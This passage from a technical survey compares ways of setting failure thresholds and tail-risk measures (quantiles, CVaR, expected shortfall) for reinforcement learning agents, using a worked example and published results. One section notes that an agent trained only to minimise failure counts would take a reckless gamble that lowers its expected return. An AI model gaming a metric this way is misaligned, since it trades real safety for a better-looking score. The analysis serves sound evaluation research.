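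The formal guarantee can be very weak at the settings researchers use. One experiment by Simão and colleagues uses environments with 50 situations and 4 actions, returns between 0 and 1, and N = 7. With δ = 0.05, the main term in their bound for ζ is at least 14, whatever the discount factor. Guaranteeing that the new policy loses no more than 14 is meaningless when it can lose at most 1. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the guarantee as requiring a substantial amount of data, and Engelen and colleagues note that researchers often choose N by hand. The case for using SPIBB in practice therefore rests mostly on experiments.

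In the helicopter task, an episode ends with a reward of −1 if the helicopter flies too fast. If it leaves the permitted area, the reward is between −1 and 10, depending on how close it is to a target corner. Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each algorithm and evaluated the resulting policies. Soft-SPIBB is a more flexible variant of SPIBB, RaMDP lowers the reward of rarely recorded actions, and Double-DQN is a standard algorithm without a safety mechanism. Both SPIBB methods in the table had access to the true baseline.

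| Algorithm | Recorded steps per dataset | Policies better than baseline | Average performance | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | 3,000 | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 3,000 | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 |
| RaMDP | 3,000 | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| Double-DQN | 3,000 | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| SPIBB | 10,000 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| Soft-SPIBB | 10,000 | 100.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| RaMDP | 10,000 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
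| Double-DQN | 10,000 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With 10,000 steps, RaMDP does much better on average than the baseline's 2.27, but about one in eight of its policies does not beat the baseline, and the worst 1% average no more than 0.23. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* reports a similar pattern for RaMDP in a grid task, where a very good mean "hides some catastrophic runs" on small datasets. A catastrophic run here is a whole training run that ends in a bad policy. The 1% quantile in the table is the performance below which 1% of the trained policies fall. A SPIBB policy with an average return of 2.39 might crash in some episodes, which these figures would not show.

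### A mistake rate over datasets

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the mistake rate as the probability that an algorithm returns a policy whose true value is lower than the baseline's. Each episode in this work is a single decision, such as whether to treat a patient.

The algorithm first learns a policy that may abstain. During learning, an abstention earns the average of the outcomes with and without treatment, plus a small bonus. The algorithm finds the policy that looks best on half of the training data and collects others that look nearly as good. For each of these others, it makes a new policy that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among the new policies.

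Sawarni and colleagues compare the new policy with a baseline by replacing every abstention with the baseline's decision. They estimate the difference in value on separate test data and accept the new policy only if a lower confidence bound on that difference is above zero. The algorithm tries bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in turn and returns the first policy that passes. Each extra test is another chance to accept a bad policy by luck, so with an overall δ of 0.05, each of the five tests has an error limit of 0.01.

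The tests of the method used simulated people, each with five random features between 0 and 1. The effect of treatment was 2(X₁ + X₂ − 1), so it helped people whose first two features added up to more than 1 and harmed people whose total was less than 1. Each dataset had 200 to 5,000 people, and the tests varied the noise in the results and the gap between the baseline and the best possible policy. Because the researchers had simulated each person's result both with and without treatment, they could calculate whether a new policy was really better.

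Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the mistake rate stayed at or below 0.05. With 500 people or fewer, a simpler method that tests the policy with the highest estimated value did better overall. With 1,000 or more, the abstention method improved on the baseline most often. The main text gives 100 repetitions for each setting, and the appendix gives 500. The difference affects the precision of each setting's mistake rate, since a true rate of 5% would typically produce 3 to 7 mistakes in 100 repetitions.

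Like the guarantee for SPIBB, the mistake rate is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how many patients are harmed. Suppose a new policy improves results by 0.1 for each of 900 patients and worsens them by 0.3 for each of the other 100. The average gain is 0.06, so returning this policy doesn't count as a mistake, although one patient in ten is worse off.

### Experts, mentors and the agent without its caution

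An expert is a much stricter baseline than a random policy, and doing worse than an expert is often harmless. If a parking task deducts 1 point per second, an agent that parks safely in 40 seconds scores worse every time than an expert who takes 20. But in surgery or air traffic control, expert performance may be the minimum acceptable. Experts also choose their conditions. If human drivers stay home in heavy snow and the agent has to drive in it, their returns differ partly because of the weather.

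Experts can fail too. In one of its theoretical constructions, *Certified Safety Curation* assumes that every expert episode is safe, which real experts can't guarantee. A mentor who takes over control from an agent can also fail, and the guarantees that Ebtekar and Cohen prove are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor acts during part of an episode, the agent's return also reflects the mentor's actions, so comparing the two no longer isolates the agent's own behaviour.

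Researchers can measure the effect of an agent's cautious component by training the same agent without it. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that defend a computer network. It counts an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeds 8, which corresponds to a coordinated attack on several machines. The share of catastrophic episodes was 3.5% without a constraint on operational cost and 0% with it.

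However, the constrained agent had a lower average return over its worst 10% of episodes (−9,694, compared with −5,864 without the constraint) because it accepts a lower return in exchange for limiting its costs. A return threshold based on the unconstrained agent could therefore make the constrained one look more dangerous, even though it had no catastrophic episodes. The unconstrained agents also rank differently on the two measures. One with a simpler network averaged a worse −6,226 over its worst 10% of episodes, but only 1.5% of its episodes were catastrophic.

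Results vary between training runs, so this comparison needs several runs of each version. Even then, it only measures one version relative to the other. In the worked example, the cautious agent has 90% fewer episodes with a return of −100 than the ordinary agent, but it still has 2 in 1,000. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what a return of −100 represents, not on how often the ordinary agent gets one.

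## How a baseline's returns become failure thresholds

A baseline policy's returns vary from episode to episode. In the worked example, the baseline usually gets 60, sometimes 40 and occasionally 10, with a mean of 57.7. To count the episodes that are much worse than the baseline, an evaluator needs a rule for turning these returns into a single failure threshold. Reasonable rules can give different thresholds, so the choice of rule can change which episodes count as failures.

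### Fractions, margins and quantiles

If m is the baseline's mean return and f is a fraction between 0 and 1, the fraction rule is

τ = f × m.

With f = 0.5, the threshold in the worked example is 28.85. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses a fraction for agents that learn while doing real work, such as digital marketing or healthcare. At every point, the total expected reward of the policies the agent has followed must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's expected total from the same starting state. With α = 0.1, the agent's total may be up to 10% below the baseline's.

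Because this limit applies to a running total, good early episodes can offset bad later ones. Suppose the baseline's expected return is 57.7 and the agent follows policies with an expected return of 100 for ten episodes. It could then follow policies with an expected return of 0 for nine more, since its total of 1,000 would still be above 0.9 × 19 × 57.7 ≈ 987. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by requiring that the policy's expected reward never be much worse than the baseline's in any episode. The actual reward in an episode can still fall far below its expected value by chance.

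The margin rule subtracts a fixed number of points, d, from the baseline's mean:

τ = m − d.

With d = 20, the threshold is 37.7. The guarantee for SPIBB has the same form, with ζ as the margin, but it applies to a policy's expected return. A margin is easiest to justify when each point of return represents something clear, such as a dollar.

The quantile rule uses the baseline's own bad episodes:

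τ = Q_p,

where Q_p is the lowest return x such that at least a share p of the baseline's episodes have a return of x or less. To find the 5th percentile in the worked example, an evaluator sorts the 1,000 returns from worst to best and takes the 50th, which is 40.

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared agents with an expert using a quantile of the cost per run, where lower is better. The agents learned to control simulated robots by imitating recordings of the expert. The quantile was the value at risk (VaR) at 0.9, the cost that 90% of runs did not exceed, which corresponds to the 10th percentile of returns. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the VaR was −3,755 for the expert, −1,758 for an agent trained with a standard imitation method and −3,746 for one trained with the paper's risk-averse version.

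They did not count how many runs went beyond the expert's level, but an agent whose VaR is higher than the expert's must exceed that level in more than 10% of its runs. In their samples of 50 runs, this applies to the standard method on all five tasks and to the risk-averse method on four.

Santara and colleagues also plotted the tails of some of these distributions, showing the region more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the worked example, two standard deviations below the baseline's mean is about 42.8, and 10% of the baseline's episodes fall below it, compared with about 2.3% for a normal distribution. Setting the threshold a given number of standard deviations below the mean therefore doesn't fix how often the baseline itself fails, whereas setting it at a quantile roughly does.

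### Positions between two scores

A threshold can also lie at a chosen position between a low reference score L and a high one U:

τ = L + λ(U − L).

The threshold is L when λ = 0 and U when λ = 1. Reinforcement learning researchers often put a random policy at the low end and a human or other expert at the high end. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Mnih and colleagues reported scores this way in 2015, with random play at 0 and human performance at 1. In CartPole, if a random policy scores 25 points and a good agent scores 500, λ = 0.1 gives a threshold of 72.5.

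This scale becomes unstable when its two ends are close together. If a random policy gets 50 and an expert gets 52, a return of 40 has a position of (40 − 50) / (52 − 50) = −5, which looks disastrous although the agent is only 10 points below the random policy.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* defines its degree η the same way, but measures down from the baseline value, which is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The degree is the fraction of the distance from there down to the orthogonal value. The paper justifies using the orthogonal value as a second reference score with the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. This is worse than having no robot but hardly a catastrophe, and a baseline alone provides no scale for measuring how much worse it is.

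The orthogonal value is the expected return of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. In Minecraft, a computer game where players build cities out of blocks, it could be the value of a world in which every block is random. In the paper's worked example, a small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Performance is therefore 0.5-catastrophic at about 3.9 or below, where at least half of the baseline's advantage over the orthogonal value is lost.

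Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy previously used the value that a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. In the paper, they consider this problematic because it depends on what such an agent would be likely to do in a particular environment. They also reject random actions as either end of the scale, because their effects vary so much between environments.

Like their earlier threshold, the new definition concerns expected return, so an evaluator who applies its formula to single episodes changes its meaning.

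### Comparing episodes from the same start

Some episodes start in harder situations than others. A single threshold ignores this, so an evaluator may prefer to run both policies from each starting state i and take the difference between their returns:

Dᵢ = Gᵢ − Bᵢ, with a failure if Dᵢ < −d.

Here Gᵢ is the agent's return and Bᵢ is the baseline's. If the baseline gets 10 from a difficult start, an agent that gets 20 has done better, although its return is below every threshold discussed so far.

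*FailPoint-X* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for robot policies in simulation. It restores the simulation to a moment near the start of a failure, then runs the original policy and its alternatives from there. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) has a theoretical counterpart, in which a policy counts as an improvement only if its expected return from every state is at least as high as the baseline's.

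Actual returns are difficult to compare because they depend partly on luck. Garcelon and colleagues considered requiring an agent's actual rewards to keep up with the baseline's, but concluded that no algorithm could guarantee this, because even the best possible policy would sometimes violate the requirement through bad luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps, so the requirement would become looser over time.

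In the worked example, suppose all starts are equally hard and an evaluator compares the baseline with a second run of itself. With d = 10, the second run "fails" in about 9% of pairs, mostly because it gets 40 when the first run gets 60. With d = 20, the failure rate drops to about 1%. In a simulator, using the same random numbers for both runs reduces these failures, but only until the policies choose different actions.

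The evaluator also has to record which agent episode is paired with which baseline episode, because the totals in the table of returns don't always determine the number of failures. With d = 20, the cautious agent has 2 failures under any pairing. The ordinary agent could have anywhere from 20 to 50, because its returns of 20 are failures when paired with a baseline return of 60 but not with one of 40 or 10.

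### Failure rates in the worked example

For the rest of the worked example, a major failure is an episode with a return below 40, the baseline's 5th percentile. A catastrophic failure is one with a return below 0, the return an agent gets by doing nothing. Both thresholds are illustrative.

| | Baseline policy | Ordinary agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major failures (return below 40) | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) | 2 (0.2%) |
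| Catastrophic failures (return below 0) | 0 (0%) | 20 (2%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The ordinary agent is the worst of the three on both measures. The cautious agent has two major failures, fewer than the baseline, but both are catastrophic, and the baseline has no catastrophic failures. Whether the cautious agent or the baseline is safer depends on how much worse a return of −100 is than a return of 10.

The baseline falls below its own 5th percentile in only 1% of episodes, not the 5% one might expect, because 90 of its episodes have a return of exactly 40, the threshold, and only lower returns count as major failures. If the evaluator also counted returns of exactly 40, the baseline would have 100 major failures and the cautious agent 30.

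Published definitions do not always make clear whether a return exactly at the threshold counts as a failure. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines a "reward fault" in words as an episode whose total reward is less than a threshold, but its formula also includes episodes exactly at the threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure in words as a return that does not exceed the success threshold, but its formula counts only returns below the threshold. In that paper's simplest case, finishing the task earns 1 point and the threshold is also 1, so the definition in words, read literally, would count every success as a failure.

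Searches of research preprints found no experiment that reports both a major and a catastrophic failure rate using cut-offs on return. The two definitions above each use one threshold, and the 2022 work leaves detecting reward faults for later. *Zero Collapse* (2026) uses two fixed cut-offs but applies them to whole training runs. A run has collapsed if its reward reached 5 at some point but averaged less than 1 over the last 100 rounds of training. It counts as "sustained high" if that average is at least 5.

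Other experiments report a catastrophic rate on its own. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* reports one for its network-defence agents, but sets the threshold on the alert level. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), a large penalty for episodes that end early reduced the catastrophic failure rate from 4.2% to 0.2% across six simulated patients. A fixed cut-off on return would have been a poor measure of this improvement, because the penalty lowers the return of every episode that ends early.

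### Shifting and rescaling the rewards

Adding the same number to every return doesn't change how any agent behaves, so it shouldn't change the number of failures. A threshold set at half the baseline's mean return fails this test. Before anything is added, that threshold is 28.85 and gives the same major failure counts as a threshold of 40: 10 for the baseline, 50 for the ordinary agent and 2 for the cautious one.

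If the designer adds 50 points to every episode's return, the baseline's mean rises to 107.7 and the threshold to 53.85. The ordinary agent's returns of 20 become 70, which is above the new threshold, so its failures drop from 50 to 20. The baseline's worst return becomes 60, so its failures drop from 10 to 0. The cautious agent still has 2 failures.

This happens because a fraction of the mean is a position between 0 and the mean, and the bonus raises every return but leaves 0 where it was. An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring from the return of doing nothing, which the bonus raises from 0 to 50. The halfway point is then 50 + 0.5 × (107.7 − 50) = 78.85, which is 50 more than before, so all the counts stay the same.

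A fixed margin has a different weakness because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer divides every reward by 10, the baseline's mean becomes 5.77, and a margin of 20 puts the threshold at −14.23. The ordinary agent's worst return is now −10, so the agent has no failures unless the evaluator also divides the margin by 10.

| Rule | Threshold in the worked example | Failure counts after adding 50 to every return | Failure counts after dividing every reward by 10 |
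|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline's mean | 28.85 | Change | Stay the same |
| 20 points below the baseline's mean | 37.7 | Stay the same | Change |
| Baseline's 5th percentile | 40 | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Halfway from doing nothing to the baseline's mean | 28.85 | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| 20 points below the baseline from the same start | Differs by start | Stay the same | Change |

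The quantile rule is the most robust because it depends only on the order of the returns. But adding a bonus to every step can change that order, and therefore the quantile, when episodes differ in length. In cliff walking, a safe walk of 119 moves and a 20-move trip with a fall both have a return of −119. An extra point per move raises the safe walk's return to 0 but raises the other return only to −99.

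The same problem arises for a cut-off with no baseline. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's values η-catastrophic if ever more powerful optimisation for them brings expected human value down to a level η or lower. Shifting a value scale or multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so a level such as 0.3 means nothing unless the scale is fixed. One of the paper's models therefore assigns 0 to the worst imaginable outcome and 1 to the best.

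Their railway example shows that the choice of level still matters. An agent controls two trains at a junction. Humans assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to one train making an unnecessary turn, and 0 to a crash. With η = 0.1, only an agent that ranks the crash highest has catastrophic values. With η = 0.5, an agent that ranks the 0.4 turn highest also has catastrophic values, even though that turn only causes a delay.

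### Negative baseline means

A fraction of the mean doesn't work as a failure threshold when the mean is negative, because the fraction is higher than the mean. If a cliff-walking baseline always reaches the goal in 20 moves, its mean is −20 and half of that is −10, so all of its episodes count as failures. The same happens in the worked example if the designer subtracts 70 from every return. The baseline's mean becomes −12.3, half of it is −6.15, and even the usual return, now −10, is below the threshold. Garcelon and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no reward is negative.

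One repair is to subtract a share of the mean's absolute value:

τ = m − (1 − f)|m|.

When the mean is positive, this is the same as the original rule. For the cliff-walking baseline it gives −30, which is at least on the correct side of the mean. Santara and colleagues use an absolute value for the same reason, to express the gap between an agent and the expert as a percentage. On Hopper, the standard imitation agent is 53% worse than the expert by this measure. Dividing by the expert's negative cost instead would make it look 53% better.

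But even with the absolute value, the rule still depends on where 0 lies. Adding 3,000 to every Hopper cost would change the same gap to 265%. In the shifted version of the worked example, the repaired threshold is −18.45 and the baseline has 100 failures instead of 10. The rule also allows almost no loss if the mean is close to 0. A margin or a quantile avoids these problems.

### Moving the threshold by one point

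The failure counts in the worked example depend heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold for major failures from 40 to 41 on the same episodes also counts those with a return of 40. The baseline's rate rises from 1% to 10% and the cautious agent's from 0.2% to 3%, while the ordinary agent's stays at 5%. The ordinary agent now appears safer than the baseline.

Counting failures for every possible threshold makes such jumps visible:

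| Failure threshold | Baseline policy | Ordinary agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above −100, up to 10 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Above 10, up to 20 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Above 20, up to 40 | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| Above 40, up to 60 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Above 60, up to 75 | 1,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Above 75, up to 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

The cautious agent fails less often than the ordinary agent at every threshold up to 75. Above that, its normal return of 75 counts as a failure, as it would if the threshold were taken from the ordinary agent's usual performance. The baseline and the ordinary agent switch order at a threshold of 40, so a claim about which of them fails less often needs a justified threshold.

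These jumps are abrupt because the example has only a few possible returns. If returns were spread over a wide range, moving the threshold by one point would usually change the counts only a little. Returns in real tasks can still cluster, for instance when many episodes end the same way or reach the same time limit.

Time limits can have a similar effect on success rates. In one set of tests in *FailPoint-X*, the original robot policy succeeded in 77.2% of episodes with a limit of 1,200 steps, but in only 62.2% with a tighter limit based on the length of a demonstration of each task. Counting each demonstration frame as two steps instead of one would double the tighter limit and raise the success rate to 76.1%, reducing the failure rate from about 38% to 24%.

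*SafeExplorer* (2026) shows one way to avoid relying on a single cut-off. It counts how often a simulated robot falls during training before its average reward reaches a success threshold and stays there. It plots this count for a range of thresholds, with a dotted line at the one used for the main results. The graph also shows how many training runs reached each threshold. Without those numbers, a method could appear to need few falls only because its worst runs never succeeded. An evaluator can plot failures the same way, with the threshold on one axis and each policy's failure rate on the other.

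### Who should set the threshold, and when

A developer who sees the results first can choose the threshold that suits them. In the worked example, the maker of the ordinary agent would prefer a threshold of 41 to one of 40. The simplest protection is to run the baseline, then fix and publish the threshold before running the new agents. Someone other than the developer could also choose the threshold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* follows a similar principle when it averages over possible environments and preferences. Its probabilities represent the uncertainty of the designer or a third party rather than the agent's own beliefs, because those beliefs are part of what is being evaluated.

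The threshold also shouldn't move each time a new agent replaces the baseline. If each replacement may lose 10% of its predecessor's mean return, then after five replacements the mean can fall to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the original, even though every agent passed its own test. Keeping the first threshold, or at least reporting results for both the old and new thresholds, makes this decline visible.

A more basic problem is that a threshold based on the baseline measures departures from the baseline's usual returns, which may have little to do with harm. If a baseline always gets between 59 and 61, an agent that gets 58 falls below every quantile of its returns, even if nobody would notice the difference. Conversely, if a baseline crashes in 6% of its trips and a crash always has the lowest return, its 5th percentile equals the return of a crash. With that percentile as the threshold, an agent that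 crashes with the same return is not below it, so the evaluator counts no failure.

People who know the consequences of a catastrophic failure are better placed to set the threshold for it. For a medical device or a vehicle, these are people who understand the injuries it could cause and, ideally, those who would suffer them. In glucose control, dangerously low blood sugar is harmful regardless of what the previous controller usually achieved. The threshold of 0 in the worked example has a similar justification, as long as doing nothing is harmless.

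The baseline is more useful for major failures, where the concern is often that a new agent does much worse than users have come to expect. But a low return may only mean that the agent was slow. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, for example, illustrates a reward fault with a car that drives at 25 miles per hour the whole time.

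## Failure frequency compared with other measures of the tail

An evaluator finds the failure frequency by fixing a failure threshold and counting how often episodes cross it. Other measures of the tail describe how bad the failures are, or how bad the worst episodes are, where the evaluator chooses what share of episodes to include. These measures can rank the same agents differently than failure frequency does.

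### Five measures

As a function of the threshold τ, the failure frequency is

F(τ) = P(G < τ).

The quantile Q_p, or value at risk, is the highest return among the worst fraction p of episodes, and CVaR_p is the average return over that fraction. For 1,000 episodes and p = 10%, CVaR_p is the average of the 100 lowest returns. The worst observed return is the lowest one in the sample.

The expected shortfall below a threshold measures how far episodes fall below it:

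S(τ) = E[max(τ − G, 0)].

Each episode below the threshold contributes its distance below it to S(τ), and every other episode contributes 0. Dividing S(τ) by F(τ) gives the mean distance below the threshold among failures alone. The name can cause confusion because Chan and colleagues also call CVaR "expected shortfall".

The three policies in the worked example have these values:

| Measure | Baseline policy | Ordinary agent | Cautious agent |
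|---|---|---|---|
| Failure frequency, threshold 40 | 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Failure frequency, threshold 0 | 0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% quantile | 40 | 100 | 75 |
| 2% quantile | 40 | −100 | 40 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 37 | 36 | 61.7 |
| CVaR, worst 2% | 25 | −100 | 26 |
| Worst observed return | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Expected shortfall below 40 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.28 |

The ordinary agent has the best 10% quantile of the three. Only 50 of its 1,000 episodes go wrong, so its 100th-worst return is still 100. It would be 100 even if the agent's 20 disasters had ended at −10,000, because a quantile does not depend on how bad the returns below it are.

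The worst observed return has the opposite problem, since a single episode determines it. It also tends to get worse as the evaluator runs more episodes. If the cautious agent's true chance of a −100 return is 0.2% per episode, a test of 100 episodes has about an 18% chance of including one, and a test of 1,000 has about an 86% chance.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

Failure frequency is the share of episodes that fall below a fixed threshold, while CVaR is the average return over a fixed share of the worst episodes. An evaluator who uses CVaR doesn't have to decide what counts as a failure, but does have to choose the share, and this choice can matter just as much.

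Over the worst 10% of episodes, CVaR is 37 for the baseline and 36 for the ordinary agent. This almost hides the ordinary agent's disasters. Its worst 100 episodes consist of 20 at −100, 30 at 20 and 50 at 100, and the 50 perfect episodes offset most of the damage:

(20 × −100 + 30 × 20 + 50 × 100) / 100 = 36.

The worst 2% of episodes are all disasters, so CVaR drops to −100. The same change in share brings the cautious agent's CVaR to 26, close to the baseline's 25, although two of the cautious agent's episodes ended at −100 and none of the baseline's did. CVaR ranks the baseline higher only when it covers less than the worst 1% of episodes.

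CVaR can also improve without any change in the failures. Suppose the ordinary agent's good episodes earned 150 instead of 100. Its CVaR over the worst 10% would rise from 36 to 61, almost matching the cautious agent's 61.7, even though the same 20 episodes would still score −100.

Every agent has a worst 10% of episodes, even one that never does anything harmful, so a CVaR alone doesn't show whether anything went wrong. It does limit failure frequency, because if the worst 10% of episodes average at least 40, at most 10% of episodes can fall below 40. This limit is loose. For the cautious agent, it is 10%, but the actual failure rate is 0.2%. An average below 40 also doesn't imply that more than 10% of episodes fail. The baseline's worst 10% average 37, yet only 1% of its episodes fall below 40.

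Published formulas for CVaR can give different results when many episodes have the same return. Chan and colleagues define it as the average of all returns at or below the quantile. For the ordinary agent and a share of 10%, the quantile is 100, and none of the agent's returns is higher. The formula therefore averages all 1,000 episodes and gives 93.6, the agent's mean return.

Santara and colleagues give a similar definition for costs, along with a second formula that handles ties correctly. Rewritten for returns, it is

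CVaR_p = max_ν { ν − E[max(ν − G, 0)] / p }.

Here ν is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the expected shortfall below it. The maximum occurs when ν is the quantile. For the ordinary agent, ν = 100 and the expected shortfall is 6.4, so CVaR is 100 − 6.4 / 0.1 = 36, as before. The two formulas agree when returns are continuous but can differ when returns have ties, as they often do in games and in tasks with time limits.

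### How earlier work measured the tail

In their 2017 work on imitation learning, Santara and colleagues compared each agent's CVaR with that of the expert it imitated:

relative CVaR = 100 × (CVaR of expert − CVaR of agent) / |CVaR of expert|.

These are costs, so a positive percentage means that the agent's worst runs were better than the expert's. On some robots, the same percentage calculated for the quantile is very different. On Hopper, the agent trained with the risk-averse method was 0.2% worse than the expert by the quantile but 39% better by CVaR. Some of the expert's worst 10% of runs cost far more than its quantile, while the agent's worst runs all had similar costs. On Walker, a two-legged robot, even the agent trained with the standard method was 1.6% worse than the expert by the quantile but 45% better by CVaR.

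CVaR is more informative in these cases, but it is sensitive to individual runs. Each CVaR averages only about five of 50 runs, so one or two falls could produce much of the gap on Hopper.

Santara and colleagues also take the standard method's higher CVaR on most tasks as a sign that its agents have high-cost runs more often than the expert. This doesn't follow from CVaR alone. CVaR here is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs for both the agents and the expert, so a higher value could come from more bad runs or from the same number of worse ones. Telling these apart requires setting a cost threshold and counting the runs that exceed it.

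If costs follow a normal distribution, CVaR equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.75 for the worst 10% of outcomes. All the tail measures can then be calculated from the mean and the standard deviation, so the choice between them matters mainly when the tail is heavier or less regular than a normal distribution's.

Two years later, Chan and colleagues distinguished dispersion (the width of a distribution) from risk (the heaviness and extent of its lower tail) in their reliability measures. They measured dispersion by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which excludes the tails by design. In the worked example, this range is 0 for all three policies because more than three quarters of each policy's episodes have the same return.

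All their measures of risk apply CVaR, but to different things:

| What CVaR averages | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Changes in score from one evaluation to the next | Sudden drops during training |
| Distance below the best score so far | Larger losses during training, including slow declines |
| Final scores of separate training runs | How bad the worst training runs are |
| Scores of repeated runs of one finished policy | How badly a finished policy can do |

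Only the last of these describes the tail of a finished policy. On the simulated control tasks, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, yet both did relatively poorly on the two measures for finished policies. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training, although their medians were similar. These results support the view that reliability needs to be measured separately, but they don't show how often any policy failed, because none of the measures counts runs below a threshold.

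Chan and colleagues wanted as few adjustable settings as possible, to limit researchers' freedom to choose the ones that favour their own method. Failure thresholds fit badly with that aim because each task needs its own. But CVaR values are also hard to compare across tasks, so Chan and colleagues divide the measures by a typical level of performance and then rank the algorithms within each task. A ranking shows which algorithm has the better tail, but not by how much.

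### When the best CVaR comes with more catastrophes

The June 2026 study *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* reports both CVaR and the rate of catastrophic episodes, meaning those with a high alert level. In each episode, five agents defend a simulated network for 500 steps while a scripted attacker tries to spread through it.

The first three methods in the table differ only in the neural network that processes the agents' observations. The fourth gives extra weight to the worst episodes during training.

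| Method | Episodes | Training runs | CVaR, worst 10% | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with attention | 600 | 3 | −5,864 | 3.5% |
| Simpler graph network | 100 | 1 | −6,108 | 1.0% |
| Plain neural network | 200 | 1 | −6,226 | 1.5% |
| Extra weight on worst episodes | 100 | 1 | −6,509 | 9.0% |
| Doing nothing | 140 | – | −8,984 | 0% |

The method with the best CVaR had a higher catastrophic rate than the two methods closest to it. However, one of those two had only one catastrophic episode in 100 and the other only three in 200, each from a single training run. Three more catastrophes for the first and four more for the second would have removed the difference.

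When the researcher trained the attention method in two longer runs of 300 episodes each, its CVaR hardly changed, at −5,848, but its catastrophic rate rose to 6.3%. CVaR alone would not have shown this increase. The method that emphasised the worst episodes during training had a worse CVaR than the plain network and six times its catastrophic rate, although this was again a single run. The study suggests that 100 episodes hadn't yet provided enough variety for the weighting to work.

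These results are weaker evidence about frequency and CVaR than they first appear, because CVaR is calculated from returns and the catastrophic rate from alerts. The rankings could differ because one measure is a frequency and the other an average, or because alerts do not always coincide with low returns. An evaluator would also need the frequency of low returns to separate these explanations.

The alert level may also be a poor measure of harm. Agents that did nothing had no catastrophic episodes out of 140, although their worst returns were far below those of the trained agents. Agents that chose valid actions at random had catastrophic episodes 10.7% of the time. It seems odd that an undefended network had none. The alert level may depend partly on what the defenders do, which would explain this result.

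### Depth and gaming at the threshold

Failure frequency gives every failure the same weight, however severe, so people who target it can lower it without making the agent much safer.

A developer who has to reduce the ordinary agent's 50 major failures could start with the mild ones or the disasters. Raising the 30 returns of 20 to 40 takes 20 points per episode and cuts the failure rate from 5% to 2%. Raising the 20 disasters to 40 takes 140 points per episode and removes fewer failures. If only the count matters, the developer will start with the mild failures and may never get to the disasters.

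An agent trained only to minimise failure frequency could behave even worse. Suppose an episode is heading for a return of 35, just below the failure threshold of 40. The agent can accept this or try a risky manoeuvre that leads to 40 with a probability of 10% and to −100 otherwise. Accepting 35 guarantees a failure, while the manoeuvre fails with a probability of 90%. The agent would therefore choose the manoeuvre, although this lowers its expected return from 35 to −86.

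Adding a second, lower threshold reveals both problems. If results below 0 count as catastrophic failures, the developer's repairs leave the catastrophic rate at 2%, and the gamble raises the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 90%. But an agent heading for −5 has the same incentive to gamble to reach 0, and once it is certain to end below 0, limiting the damage changes neither count.

Expected shortfall doesn't have this gap, because it counts every lost point. In the first gamble, the expected shortfall is 5 for accepting a return of 35 and 126 for the manoeuvre.

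Mean depth can mislead if an evaluator reports it without the frequency. The ordinary agent's 50 major failures have a mean depth of 68. After the developer repairs the 30 mild ones, the remaining 20 have a mean depth of 140, although no episode got worse. Similarly, the cautious agent has the fewest major failures of the three policies but the greatest mean depth, 140, compared with 30 for the baseline.

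Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, found the same pattern in simulated robots. Each robot had a limit on its speed or on an angle, and every step beyond the limit had a 5% chance of a large penalty. Agents see few such penalties, so direct estimates of the tail are unreliable. Their method, EVAC, instead fits a standard curve for extreme values to the tail of the predicted returns. They compared it with three other methods designed to avoid risk. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the results were:

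| Method | Steps beyond the limit | Mean overshoot | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC-DDPG | 18.9% | 0.21 | 147.8 |
| RAAC-TD3 | 14.8% | 0.21 | 46.0 |
| D-SAC | 20.2% | 0.17 | 123.6 |
| EVAC | 3.0% | 0.41 | 170.1 |

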